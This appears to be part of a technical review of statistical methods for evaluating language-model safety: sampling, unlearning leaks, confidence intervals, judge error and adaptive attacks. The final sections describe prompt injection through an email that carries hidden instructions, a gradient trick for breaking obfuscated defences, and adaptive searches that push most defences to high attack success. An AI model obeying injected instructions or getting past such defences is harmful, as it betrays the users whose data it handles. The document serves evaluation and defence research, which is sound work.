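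In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept the settings fixed and varied only the number of samples. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with no jailbreak, and drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, for a total of more than three million answers per model.

| Model | Harmful answer under greedy decoding | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
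|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000 samples per prompt.

Judge errors could account for part of the right-hand column. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of prompts even if every answer is harmless. The judge seems to have been more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, since the figure for Olmo-3-7B is only 17.9%. Still, when a result depends on one answer in thousands, the evaluator should read a sample of the flagged answers.

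Sampling can still get newer models to answer prompts that they refuse under greedy decoding. Howard and colleagues tested seven models, including Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and three versions of Gemma 4, on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. They drew ten samples for each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, between 3% and 17% of these prompts got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal, and at temperature 2, between 14.5% and 38% did. These figures overstate the harm, since an answer that isn't a refusal may be harmless, and some of the refused prompts were themselves harmless.

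Very high temperatures can also make a model's answers degenerate. At temperature 2, with the default top-p of 0.9, 99.97% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were degenerate, so Howard and colleagues used a different truncation method for that model. Evaluators who test high temperatures need to filter out gibberish, as they do when they remove the chat template.

The pattern also appears in models that reason before answering. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) introduces a safety training method and tests it at different decoding settings. The attack success rate generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, and on one of the benchmarks the rate rose markedly at temperatures above 0.8.

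### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Greedy decoding can also make unlearning look more complete than it is. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested the unlearning had worked. But when Scholten and colleagues sampled answers and calculated an upper limit on the leak rate for each question, the limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The leak rates they observed for those questions may have been lower.

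They also drew 1,024 answers per query from three older models, using harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Greedy decoding understated the toxicity of all three. In one of their unlearning tests, however, the greedy score matched the average score of the sampled answers for two of the methods. Individual answers still varied considerably, which matters because a single bad answer is enough for someone looking for a leak.

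*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures this risk directly. It scores each answer from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full leak) and defines leak@k as the expected highest score among k samples. The table shows some of its results on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, at temperature 1 with no top-p limit. NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods, and RULE-GradDiff is the paper's own.

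| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

The retrained model in the last row never saw the facts about these authors, yet it reaches 0.622 after 128 samples, probably through lucky guesses, such as naming a plausible field of study, and mistakes by the scoring model. The baseline for NPO's 0.745 is therefore 0.622, not zero. By that standard, NPO leaves some knowledge behind, while BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model. RULE-GradDiff scores so far below the retrained model that it must have learned to avoid the right answers, since ignorance alone would produce more correct guesses.

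Guessing is an even bigger problem with multiple-choice questions. A model that picks one of four options at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the WMDP score of a model unlearned with RMU rose with repeated sampling. A model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26%, but it could no longer answer properly and wrote gibberish when asked for free text.

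In these tests, top-p mattered more than temperature. With a top-p of 0.2, drawing more samples hardly increased leakage on TOFU, even at temperature 1. Without a top-p limit, leakage rose with more samples even at temperature 0.2. A top-p of 0.2 is close to greedy decoding, because it excludes every alternative whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 20%. Temperature mattered most in the reasoning-model study, but this doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because temperature can have a large effect only if top-p and top-k leave more than one token to choose from.

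### When temperature makes little difference

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model changes its decision about the same prompt. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and sampled five answers to each prompt at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt "flipped" if its five answers at a given temperature did not all get the same label. On average, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

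In principle, nothing should flip at temperature 0. Some of the variation comes from rounding differences on the graphics processor, which can also affect fine-tuning. Some comes from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the five answers were identical in 9 of the 81 flips at temperature 0, so at least those 9 were judge errors.

Many flips are also only between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 runs, 24.9% of prompts flipped at least once, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. In a separate analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, requests involving copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable.

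Flips were most common at temperature 1, but full compliance was least common there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature answers may have been too incoherent to count as compliance. Another possible reason is that sampling can produce refusals to prompts whose greedy answer is harmful, as well as harmful answers to prompts whose greedy answer is a refusal. Average harmfulness can therefore stay level or fall even as more prompts get at least one harmful answer.

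This may explain some of the contrary evidence. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of their Llama models but had no discernible effect on their Mistral models. Fine-tuning had already made both much more harmful, so sampling could also turn harmful answers into refusals. Fraser and colleagues also excluded every token less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one, which would have removed "Sure" from the example above. They compared average scores, which don't show how many prompts would get a harmful answer after repeated tries.

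Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) retested prompts produced by four jailbreak attacks. Changing the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 moved the attack success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. These prompts had already worked at least once, so resampling could easily have turned successes into refusals. The test set had only ten prompts.

The judge's temperature mattered more. Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge called the answer harmful ten times in a row. Under this rule, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%. Running the judge at temperature 0 removes most of this noise without extra compute.

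Greedy decoding gives more repeatable results. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen found that a single greedy answer matched the majority label of five greedy answers for 98.7% of prompts, compared with 90.3% for the same test at temperature 1. This repeatability is useful for checking whether an update has changed a model's usual behaviour, but it doesn't make one greedy answer a good estimate of what users will see when the model samples.

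### Predicting many attempts from a few

Reisizadeh and colleagues show how to get more out of a fixed number of samples. Suppose an evaluator draws 200 answers to a prompt and two of them leak. To estimate the chance of a leak in 100 answers, the evaluator could look at just the first 100. It is better to calculate what share of all possible groups of 100 contain at least one of the two leaks, which is

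1 − (100 × 99) / (200 × 199) ≈ 75%.

This uses all the data and gives a less noisy estimate. However, it can't predict what would happen with more than 200 answers.

One way to estimate the chance of at least one success in a larger number of attempts, N, is to measure each prompt's success rate q, compute 1 − (1 − q)^N and average the results. This gives every prompt with no successes so far a zero chance of success, however large N is. But a prompt with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and less than a 1% chance of producing none in 1,000.

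Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to deal with this. It assumes that the success rates of different prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The evaluator makes n attempts on each prompt, counts the successes, and finds the values of α and β that make those counts most probable. If ASR@n is the share of prompts broken within n attempts, the prediction for a larger number N is

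ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, suppose 70% of prompts break within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the share of unbroken prompts by 0.1^0.3, or about one half. That share falls from 30% to 15%, so the predicted ASR is 85%. With a larger α, the share of unbroken prompts would fall faster.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful prompts with three attacks, two models and two judges. Each attempt used a newly generated attack prompt as well as a new answer. SABER's predictions of the ASR at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per prompt, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious approach. Its largest error was about six points, and most of its errors were underestimates.

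Allowing more attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitalization did worse on the first attempt than one that uses a specially trained model, but it was ahead by the fifteenth.

Feng and colleagues assumed a Beta distribution and checked the fit with goodness-of-fit tests. This distribution gives every prompt some chance of breaking on each attempt, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as N grows. The results support predictions for about ten times as many attempts as the evaluator made, but they provide little evidence about a million attempts.

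Evaluators who have the model's weights can also estimate very rare harm by sampling from an altered version of the model. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. To correct for the alteration, they count each harmful answer as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the alteration made an answer 1,000 times more likely, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The sum of these counts divided by the number of samples estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers.

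With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate harmful-answer rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of including no harmful answers. For most prompts, the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

### Which rate to report

The right rate depends on who might cause the harm and what they control.

| Threat model | Decoding settings | Rate |
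|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users of a hosted product | The product's own settings | Average share of answers that are harmful |
| Attacker with access to a chat window or programming interface | Every setting users can change | Share of prompts broken within the number of attempts the service allows |
| Attacker with the weights | Any settings that produce coherent text | Share of prompts broken within the attacker's computing budget |

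*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) similarly matches ordinary sampling to interactive chat and attacker-guided search to a strong adversary. It warns that greedy decoding hides any harmful answer that isn't the model's most probable answer.

For ordinary users, the number of harmful answers depends on both the average rate and the amount of traffic. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a service with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query would produce about one harmful answer a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting how such risks grow from a small test to a large deployment. Its forecasts assume that real queries differ from the test queries only in number. That assumption is reasonable for a product with a stable group of users, but not for one that attackers have just discovered.

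For an attacker using a hosted service, the number of attempts should reflect the service's limits. If the company suspends accounts after 20 suspicious requests, the ASR at 20 attempts is a sensible starting point, and a higher number is appropriate for attackers who open several accounts. If the service doesn't let users set the temperature, the evaluator needs to test only the default.

An attacker with the weights has no such limits, and sampling takes little compute compared with fine-tuning. At 100 answers for each of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts, an evaluator would need 44,000 answers per setting. They could sample at a few combinations of temperature and top-p, then use SABER to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts for the most harmful combination.

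Counting a prompt as broken after one success also assumes that the attacker can recognise the success. Someone who wants an abusive message will recognise one, and someone looking for a password can try each answer. But someone trying to recover a technical fact from an unlearned model may get 128 different answers and have no way to tell which is right. Evaluators of unlearning should therefore also report how often the correct answer appears compared with the most common wrong one. An attacker who can't check the answers can easily pick out a fact that turns up in 60 of 128, but gets little use from one that turns up only once.

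## Choosing test prompts and computing confidence intervals

A test covers only the prompts in it, no matter how many answers the evaluator draws for each one. Real attackers will ask for other things or word the same requests differently. The evaluator therefore treats the test prompts as a sample and uses their attack success rate (ASR) to estimate the ASR over all prompts of the same kind. A different sample would have given a somewhat different result, and this variation is called sampling error.

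NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. With greedy decoding, rerunning the same 50 prompts should give nearly the same ASR, so there is little uncertainty about the ASR on those prompts, but a robustness claim is usually about the wider population.

### How large the sampling error is

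Suppose the true rate is p, and the evaluator tests n independently chosen prompts with one answer each. The standard deviation of the measured ASR, called its standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 150 prompts and a true rate of 50%, this is 4.1 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many prompts.

The quickest way to get a 95% confidence interval is to take the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the measured rate in place of p in the standard error formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method and reporting the standard error next to every score. But the method is unreliable for small tests and extreme rates, which are both common in safety work. If no attack succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. In simulated tests with 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and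 Ivanova, 2025) found that the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the problem by using the exact probabilities of each possible count. If k of n prompts get harmful answers, its two limits are the rates that satisfy

P(k or more harmful answers, if the true rate is p_low) = 2.5%

P(k or fewer harmful answers, if the true rate is p_high) = 2.5%.

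If k is zero, the lower limit is 0%, and if k equals n, the upper limit is 100%.

Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes in 150 prompts, for which the confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A reported ASR of 50% is therefore consistent with a true rate of 43% or 57%. The table shows the same calculation for other test sizes.

| Prompts | Interval if half succeed | Interval if none succeed |
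|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33.8% to 66.2% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 50 | 35.5% to 64.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 100 | 39.8% to 60.2% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 150 | 41.7% to 58.3% | 0% to 2.4% |
| 400 | 45.0% to 55.0% | 0% to 0.9% |
| 520 | 45.6% to 54.4% | 0% to 0.7% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples. The choice rarely matters much. For 75 out of 150, the Wilson interval is 42.1% to 57.9%. When the claim is that a model resists attack, a slightly wide interval is also safer than one that is too narrow. Standard statistical software computes all three in a line or two of code.

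### No successes in 50 prompts

When no attack succeeds, the upper limit is easy to work out by hand. The chance of no harmful answers to 50 prompts is (1 − p)^50, and setting this to 2.5% gives

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 7.1%.

A measured attack success rate (ASR) of 0% is compatible with a true rate of 7%. A model that gives harmful answers to 5% of such prompts would get a perfect score about 8% of the time.

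Someone who needs only an upper limit can use a one-sided interval, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on that side. The limit is then roughly 3/n for n prompts, or 6% for 50 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a one-sided limit of 0.57% for AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful prompts.

Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results altogether. If a model's true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. If the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is almost no help in distinguishing the two.

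As with repeated runs, if a model fails on 1% of prompts, it takes 299 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A 0.1% failure rate takes about 3,000 prompts, and a 0.01% rate about 30,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so a developer worried about a very rare but catastrophic kind of answer needs evidence beyond a benchmark result with no failures.

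### Telling two models apart

Comparing two models takes more prompts than most people expect. Suppose one has a true ASR of 5% and the other 10%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

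The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 432 prompts per model. A slightly more careful version, which computes the false-alarm threshold as if both models had the same rate, gives 435. With 100 prompts per model, the power is only about 27%, so nearly three quarters of such tests would find no significant difference between a model and one that is twice as harmful. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, Kaur puts the requirement at 4,670 prompts per model.

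Evaluators can often use fewer prompts if they give both models the same ones and compare the results prompt by prompt. Only prompts that one model refuses and the other complies with help show which model is safer. If the models are equally safe, each of these prompts is equally likely to favor either one.

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 20 of 200 prompts and model B to 10. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.06, which just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large between equally safe models.) The paired result depends on how much the two sets of broken prompts overlap:

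| Both models broken | Only A broken | Only B broken | Paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 19 | 9 | 0.09 |

In the top row, nearly every prompt that breaks B also breaks A, so the evidence that A is less safe is strong. In the bottom row, the models fail on mostly different prompts, so pairing doesn't help.

Miller expresses this through the variance of the difference between the two scores, which is

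[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.

The two models usually tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the covariance positive and the comparison more precise without extra prompts. With as much overlap as in the top row, an evaluator would need about 181 prompts to tell 5% from 10%, compared with 432 for separate samples. In an illustrative calculation, Miller finds that detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions even with pairing, and suggests that new test sets should have at least 1,000.

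A paired test requires the result for every prompt. Papers that publish only overall rates leave later researchers with the weaker comparison.

### Repeated answers and related prompts

Sampling ten answers to each of 100 prompts and treating them as 1,000 independent results makes the confidence interval too narrow, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If a model always complies with half of the prompts and always refuses the other half, nine of the ten answers to each prompt add no information.

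Miller separates the two kinds of variation. If V is the variance of the success rate from prompt to prompt, and W is the average variance among answers to the same prompt, then with K answers to each of n prompts the standard error is

√((V + W/K)/n).

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the W term. If the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, then V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points with one answer per prompt and 3.2 points with ten, and it approaches a minimum of 2.9 points as the number of answers grows. Treating the ten answers per prompt as 1,000 independent results would give a standard error of 1.6 points, half the correct value of 3.2.

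The simplest correction is to average the scores of the answers to each prompt and compute the standard error from the 100 averages. If the evaluator instead counts a prompt as broken when any of its answers is harmful, each prompt gives one yes-or-no result, and the Clopper–Pearson interval applies with n = 100.

Published results don't always let readers work out how often a user would get a bad response. Kaur describes a safety test in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts got a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. However, Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

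Prompts can also be related, for example when a dataset's creators write many variations on one template. Beyer and colleagues point out that the HarmfulQA dataset includes 20 questions that ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful purpose. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse most of the others.

A rough correction divides the number of prompts by the "design effect",

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

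where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For SORRY-Bench, m is 10. If ρ were 0.1, its 440 prompts would carry about as much information as 232 independent ones. This correction assumes that the groups are themselves a sample from many possible ones. It isn't needed for a claim about SORRY-Bench's own risk categories alone.

Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions about each passage. He corrects for this with a formula that adds up the correlations within each group of related questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that this formula still gives confidence intervals that are too narrow on small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

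The same caution applies to human testers. If an expert tries a hundred prompts in one session, adjusting each based on the last, Kaur counts the whole session as one independent attempt.

### How published tests choose their prompts

Most of the commonly used sets listed in Beyer and colleagues' review have between 100 and about 500 harmful prompts. Researchers often use only part of a set, and the review cites papers that tested on 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. Many researchers don't explain how they picked the prompts or list the ones they used, so other teams can't repeat the test or check whether prompts were dropped because the method did badly on them.

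Beyer and colleagues re-examined a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI to show that small samples affect prominent results. The paper reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o1, were better than competing models both at resisting harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two public datasets in the paper, reading the scores off a chart.

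| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts answered (XSTest, 250 prompts) | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |
| Harmful prompts refused (StrongREJECT, 313 prompts), automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| The same, human judges | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The XSTest difference could easily be due to chance. The StrongREJECT difference seems clear with the automated judge but nearly disappears with human judges, because the automated judge underestimated Claude's safety more than o1's. The public data alone would leave the claim inconclusive. Beyer and colleagues stress that the paper's overall finding is still sound, since OpenAI also tested on larger internal datasets. Outside researchers can't use those datasets, though.

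The two models' results were treated as independent samples because the chart doesn't show results for individual prompts. A paired test might have shown a significant difference on XSTest. The scores imply that o1 wrongly refused 18 harmless prompts and Claude 28. If both models refused at least 13 of the same prompts, the difference would be significant at the 5% level in an exact paired test.

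### Prompts that overlap with the training data

A defence will look stronger than it is if its developers test it on prompts like the ones they trained it on. The model may have learned to refuse those requests, or that style of request, without becoming safer in general. The overlap between training and test prompts can be extensive, as it was in the RepNoise study. Even datasets with different names can overlap, as JBB-Behaviors and AdvBench do.

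Training and test data can overlap in their answers as well as their questions. Attacks such as GCG try to make a model begin its answer with a set phrase, and most of the phrases supplied with HarmBench begin with "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues gave a range of models a harmless request for a blog post about a software library and measured the probability each model assigned to an answer that opened in this style. Several models with extra safety training assigned it an extremely low probability, probably because their training data included similar openings as examples of what to avoid. An attack that aims for this phrase will tend to fail on such a model, even if the model would comply in other words. The test used a single prompt, but its result is consistent with results for R2D2, a defence trained against GCG. R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same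 phrases, but remains vulnerable to one in which a language model rewrites the request freely.

Beyer and colleagues propose that dataset creators publish separate training and test portions and release new test prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter. Capability tests have the same problem, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) suggests keeping their questions or answers private. Until such datasets exist, a defence's developers can at least remove test prompts that also appear in their training data, including as close paraphrases.

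### What an interval leaves out

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty that comes from testing a random sample of prompts. It assumes that the evaluator drew the sample from the right population and judged the answers correctly. Testing more prompts narrows the interval but doesn't correct for a wrong population or misjudged answers.

The source of the test prompts can greatly affect the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model was much less harmful than the original on the SORRY-Bench prompts, but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, a group of 500 prompts from a different collection. An evaluator who had only one of these sets could have reported that the training made the model safer or less safe, depending on the set.

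Pooling the prompts doesn't resolve this. Across all four sources, the version with the best mathematics score gave harmful answers 6.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the original. With 1,840 prompts, that increase would be statistically significant under a standard test, but a different mix of sources could reverse it. The evaluator should report results for each source separately and explain why that source resembles the threat in question.

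Some prompts don't belong in a safety test. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Without any attack, models gave answers counted as harmful 31% to 52% of the time. But one prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and the researchers judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A confidence interval around these rates would accurately describe how often models answer questions that are mostly permitted. Reading a sample of the prompts before the test is enough to catch this problem.

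The judge is another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for another 17%. The exact shares are uncertain because the test used only three judges and 36 distinct prompts. Across this test and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. If an evaluator uses a single judge, adding prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the average score that judge would give. Using three judges and three wordings of the judging instructions cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost.

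Judges are least reliable on answers unlike those they were trained on. Llama Guard, for example, often labelled single-character answers unsafe. Those answers came from a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, which raised its harmfulness score from 27% to 49%. With 1,840 prompts, the sampling error on the 49% is only a little over two percentage points either way, but much of the increase probably came from the judge's mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the answers alongside the harmfulness score, and suggest rewriting the safety prompts as multiple-choice questions for a model trained to answer in that form.

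Two judges can also give different results because they measure different things. The SORRY-Bench judge checks whether the model complied with the request, while Llama Guard checks whether the answer is harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Llama model on general instructions, compliance rose overall between the first and fifth passes through the data, while harmfulness fell.

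Beyer and colleagues suggest checking a judge by reading about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. This will expose a badly broken judge, but it can't show that a judge is nearly perfect. Even if the person and the judge agree on all 100 answers, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 3.6%, which matters when the claimed ASR is 1%. Missed harmful answers also raise the upper limit on a clean result. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful answers and never flags harmless ones, the 7.1% limit for 50 prompts becomes 8.9%.

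### The cost of larger tests

The main objection to larger test sets is the amount of computation they require. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 runs of the model for every harmful prompt, so attacking 400 prompts takes more than 100 million. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets would make this research harder for university groups. They also accept that small tests can be enough when the effect is large, and cite a study that used 50 prompts to show that attacks tailored to each model succeed nearly every time.

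That argument works better for attacks than for defences. If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts, the lower limit on its success rate is 92.9%, which is more than enough to show that the model isn't safe. If a defence stops all 50, the upper limit on its failure rate is 7.1%, which may be too high.

Small custom subsets also create work for other teams. A team that wants to compare its method with a published one has to rerun the published method on its own prompts or run its own method on someone else's subset. Beyer and colleagues therefore propose that each dataset include a small, fixed development portion for quick experiments, and that papers be required to use the full set for their main claims. They recognise that reviewers might come to accept results from the small portion as sufficient, so they want the documentation to state which claims each portion can support, and reviewers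 to insist on the full set for important claims.

Limited resources are a much weaker reason to use few prompts when testing fine-tuning attacks, because extra prompts require no further training. If no harmful responses are observed, going from 100 prompts to the 1,840 that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used lowers the upper confidence limit on the harmful response rate from 3.6% to 0.2%.

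## Adapting the attack to the defence

Testing more prompts gives a better estimate of how often an attack succeeds, but only for that attack. A real attacker who fails can study the defence and try something else, so the evaluator has to decide whether the tester may do the same.

A static attack is one that the evaluator fixes before knowing the defence, such as a published list of jailbreak prompts. An adaptive attack is one that a person designs, or a program revises, to get past a particular defence. Many tests fall in between. Some run a general search method such as GCG on the defended model without adapting it to the defence. Others find attack prompts using an undefended model and then try them on the defended one.

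### How a weak defence passes a static test

Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks exact copies of the 520 AdvBench prompts. The attack success rate on AdvBench falls to 0%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval puts the true rate below 0.7%. But changing one word of a prompt gets it past the filter. The interval is misleading because the developer built the defence around these particular prompts.

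Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, turn this into an informal rule: for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Most real defences are better than the word-for-word filter, since training on known attacks usually helps against similar ones. But if the test uses only similar attacks, it can't show how the defence handles other kinds.

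Much of the recent evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, an email the model is asked to summarise might contain an instruction to forward the user's private data. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of cases in which the model carries out the attacker's instruction.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why defences against prompt injection often fail when the attacker adapts. Most of them check whether incoming text resembles a known attack, in its wording or in its effect on the model. The attacker writes that text and can reword it until the defence no longer recognises it. He, Wang and colleagues argue that a defence should instead check whether the model's next action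 follows from the user's request, because the attacker can't change that request.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had already faced this problem with adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier mislabel them. Attackers usually find these images by using the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error.

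*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all of which were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made the gradient useless for finding images that fool the classifier, although such images still existed. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to these seven defences and broke six completely and one partially, within the original threat models.

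One of their adaptations is easy to follow. Some defences clean up an image x with a function g before passing it to the classifier f, and g has no usable gradient. But the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so g(x) ≈ x and the derivative of g is roughly 1. The attacker can run the image through the whole defence as usual and leave out the cleaning step only when computing the gradient:

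∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The approximation is rough, but over many steps it is good enough to find an adversarial example. An evaluator who ran the standard attack unchanged would have reported that the defence worked. TAR looked robust for a similar reason. The standard attack often failed in its unstable first steps until Qi and colleagues lengthened the warmup.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences and broke every one, although almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. Some papers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, and others had made their attacks too complicated to work well.

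Tramèr and colleagues expected one defence to hold because it had been tested so carefully. In one version, a classifier labels the image, and a separate detector for that label then decides whether to accept it, so an attacker must fool the classifier and one detector. The developers' own attack also tried to raise the scores of other detectors, which wasted part of the small change to the image that the threat model allows. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one label at a time, and accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

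### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. They attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had a reported ASR near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, had a reported ASR of 2%, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every prompt in the team's HarmBench test.

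The automated attacks all run in a loop in which a program proposes attack prompts, scores the target model's responses, and keeps and revises the most promising prompts. In one version, the program is a language model that trains on its own successes, and the researchers gave it the method section of the paper describing the defence. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because a search can exploit flaws in the scoring. For example, the attacking model once learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times.

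The table gives some of the prompt injection results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar. The static attack is a standard text supplied with the benchmark, and the adaptive attack is a search with up to 800 queries per case.

| Model | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
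| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON (compares two runs) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON | 66% | 0% | 71% |

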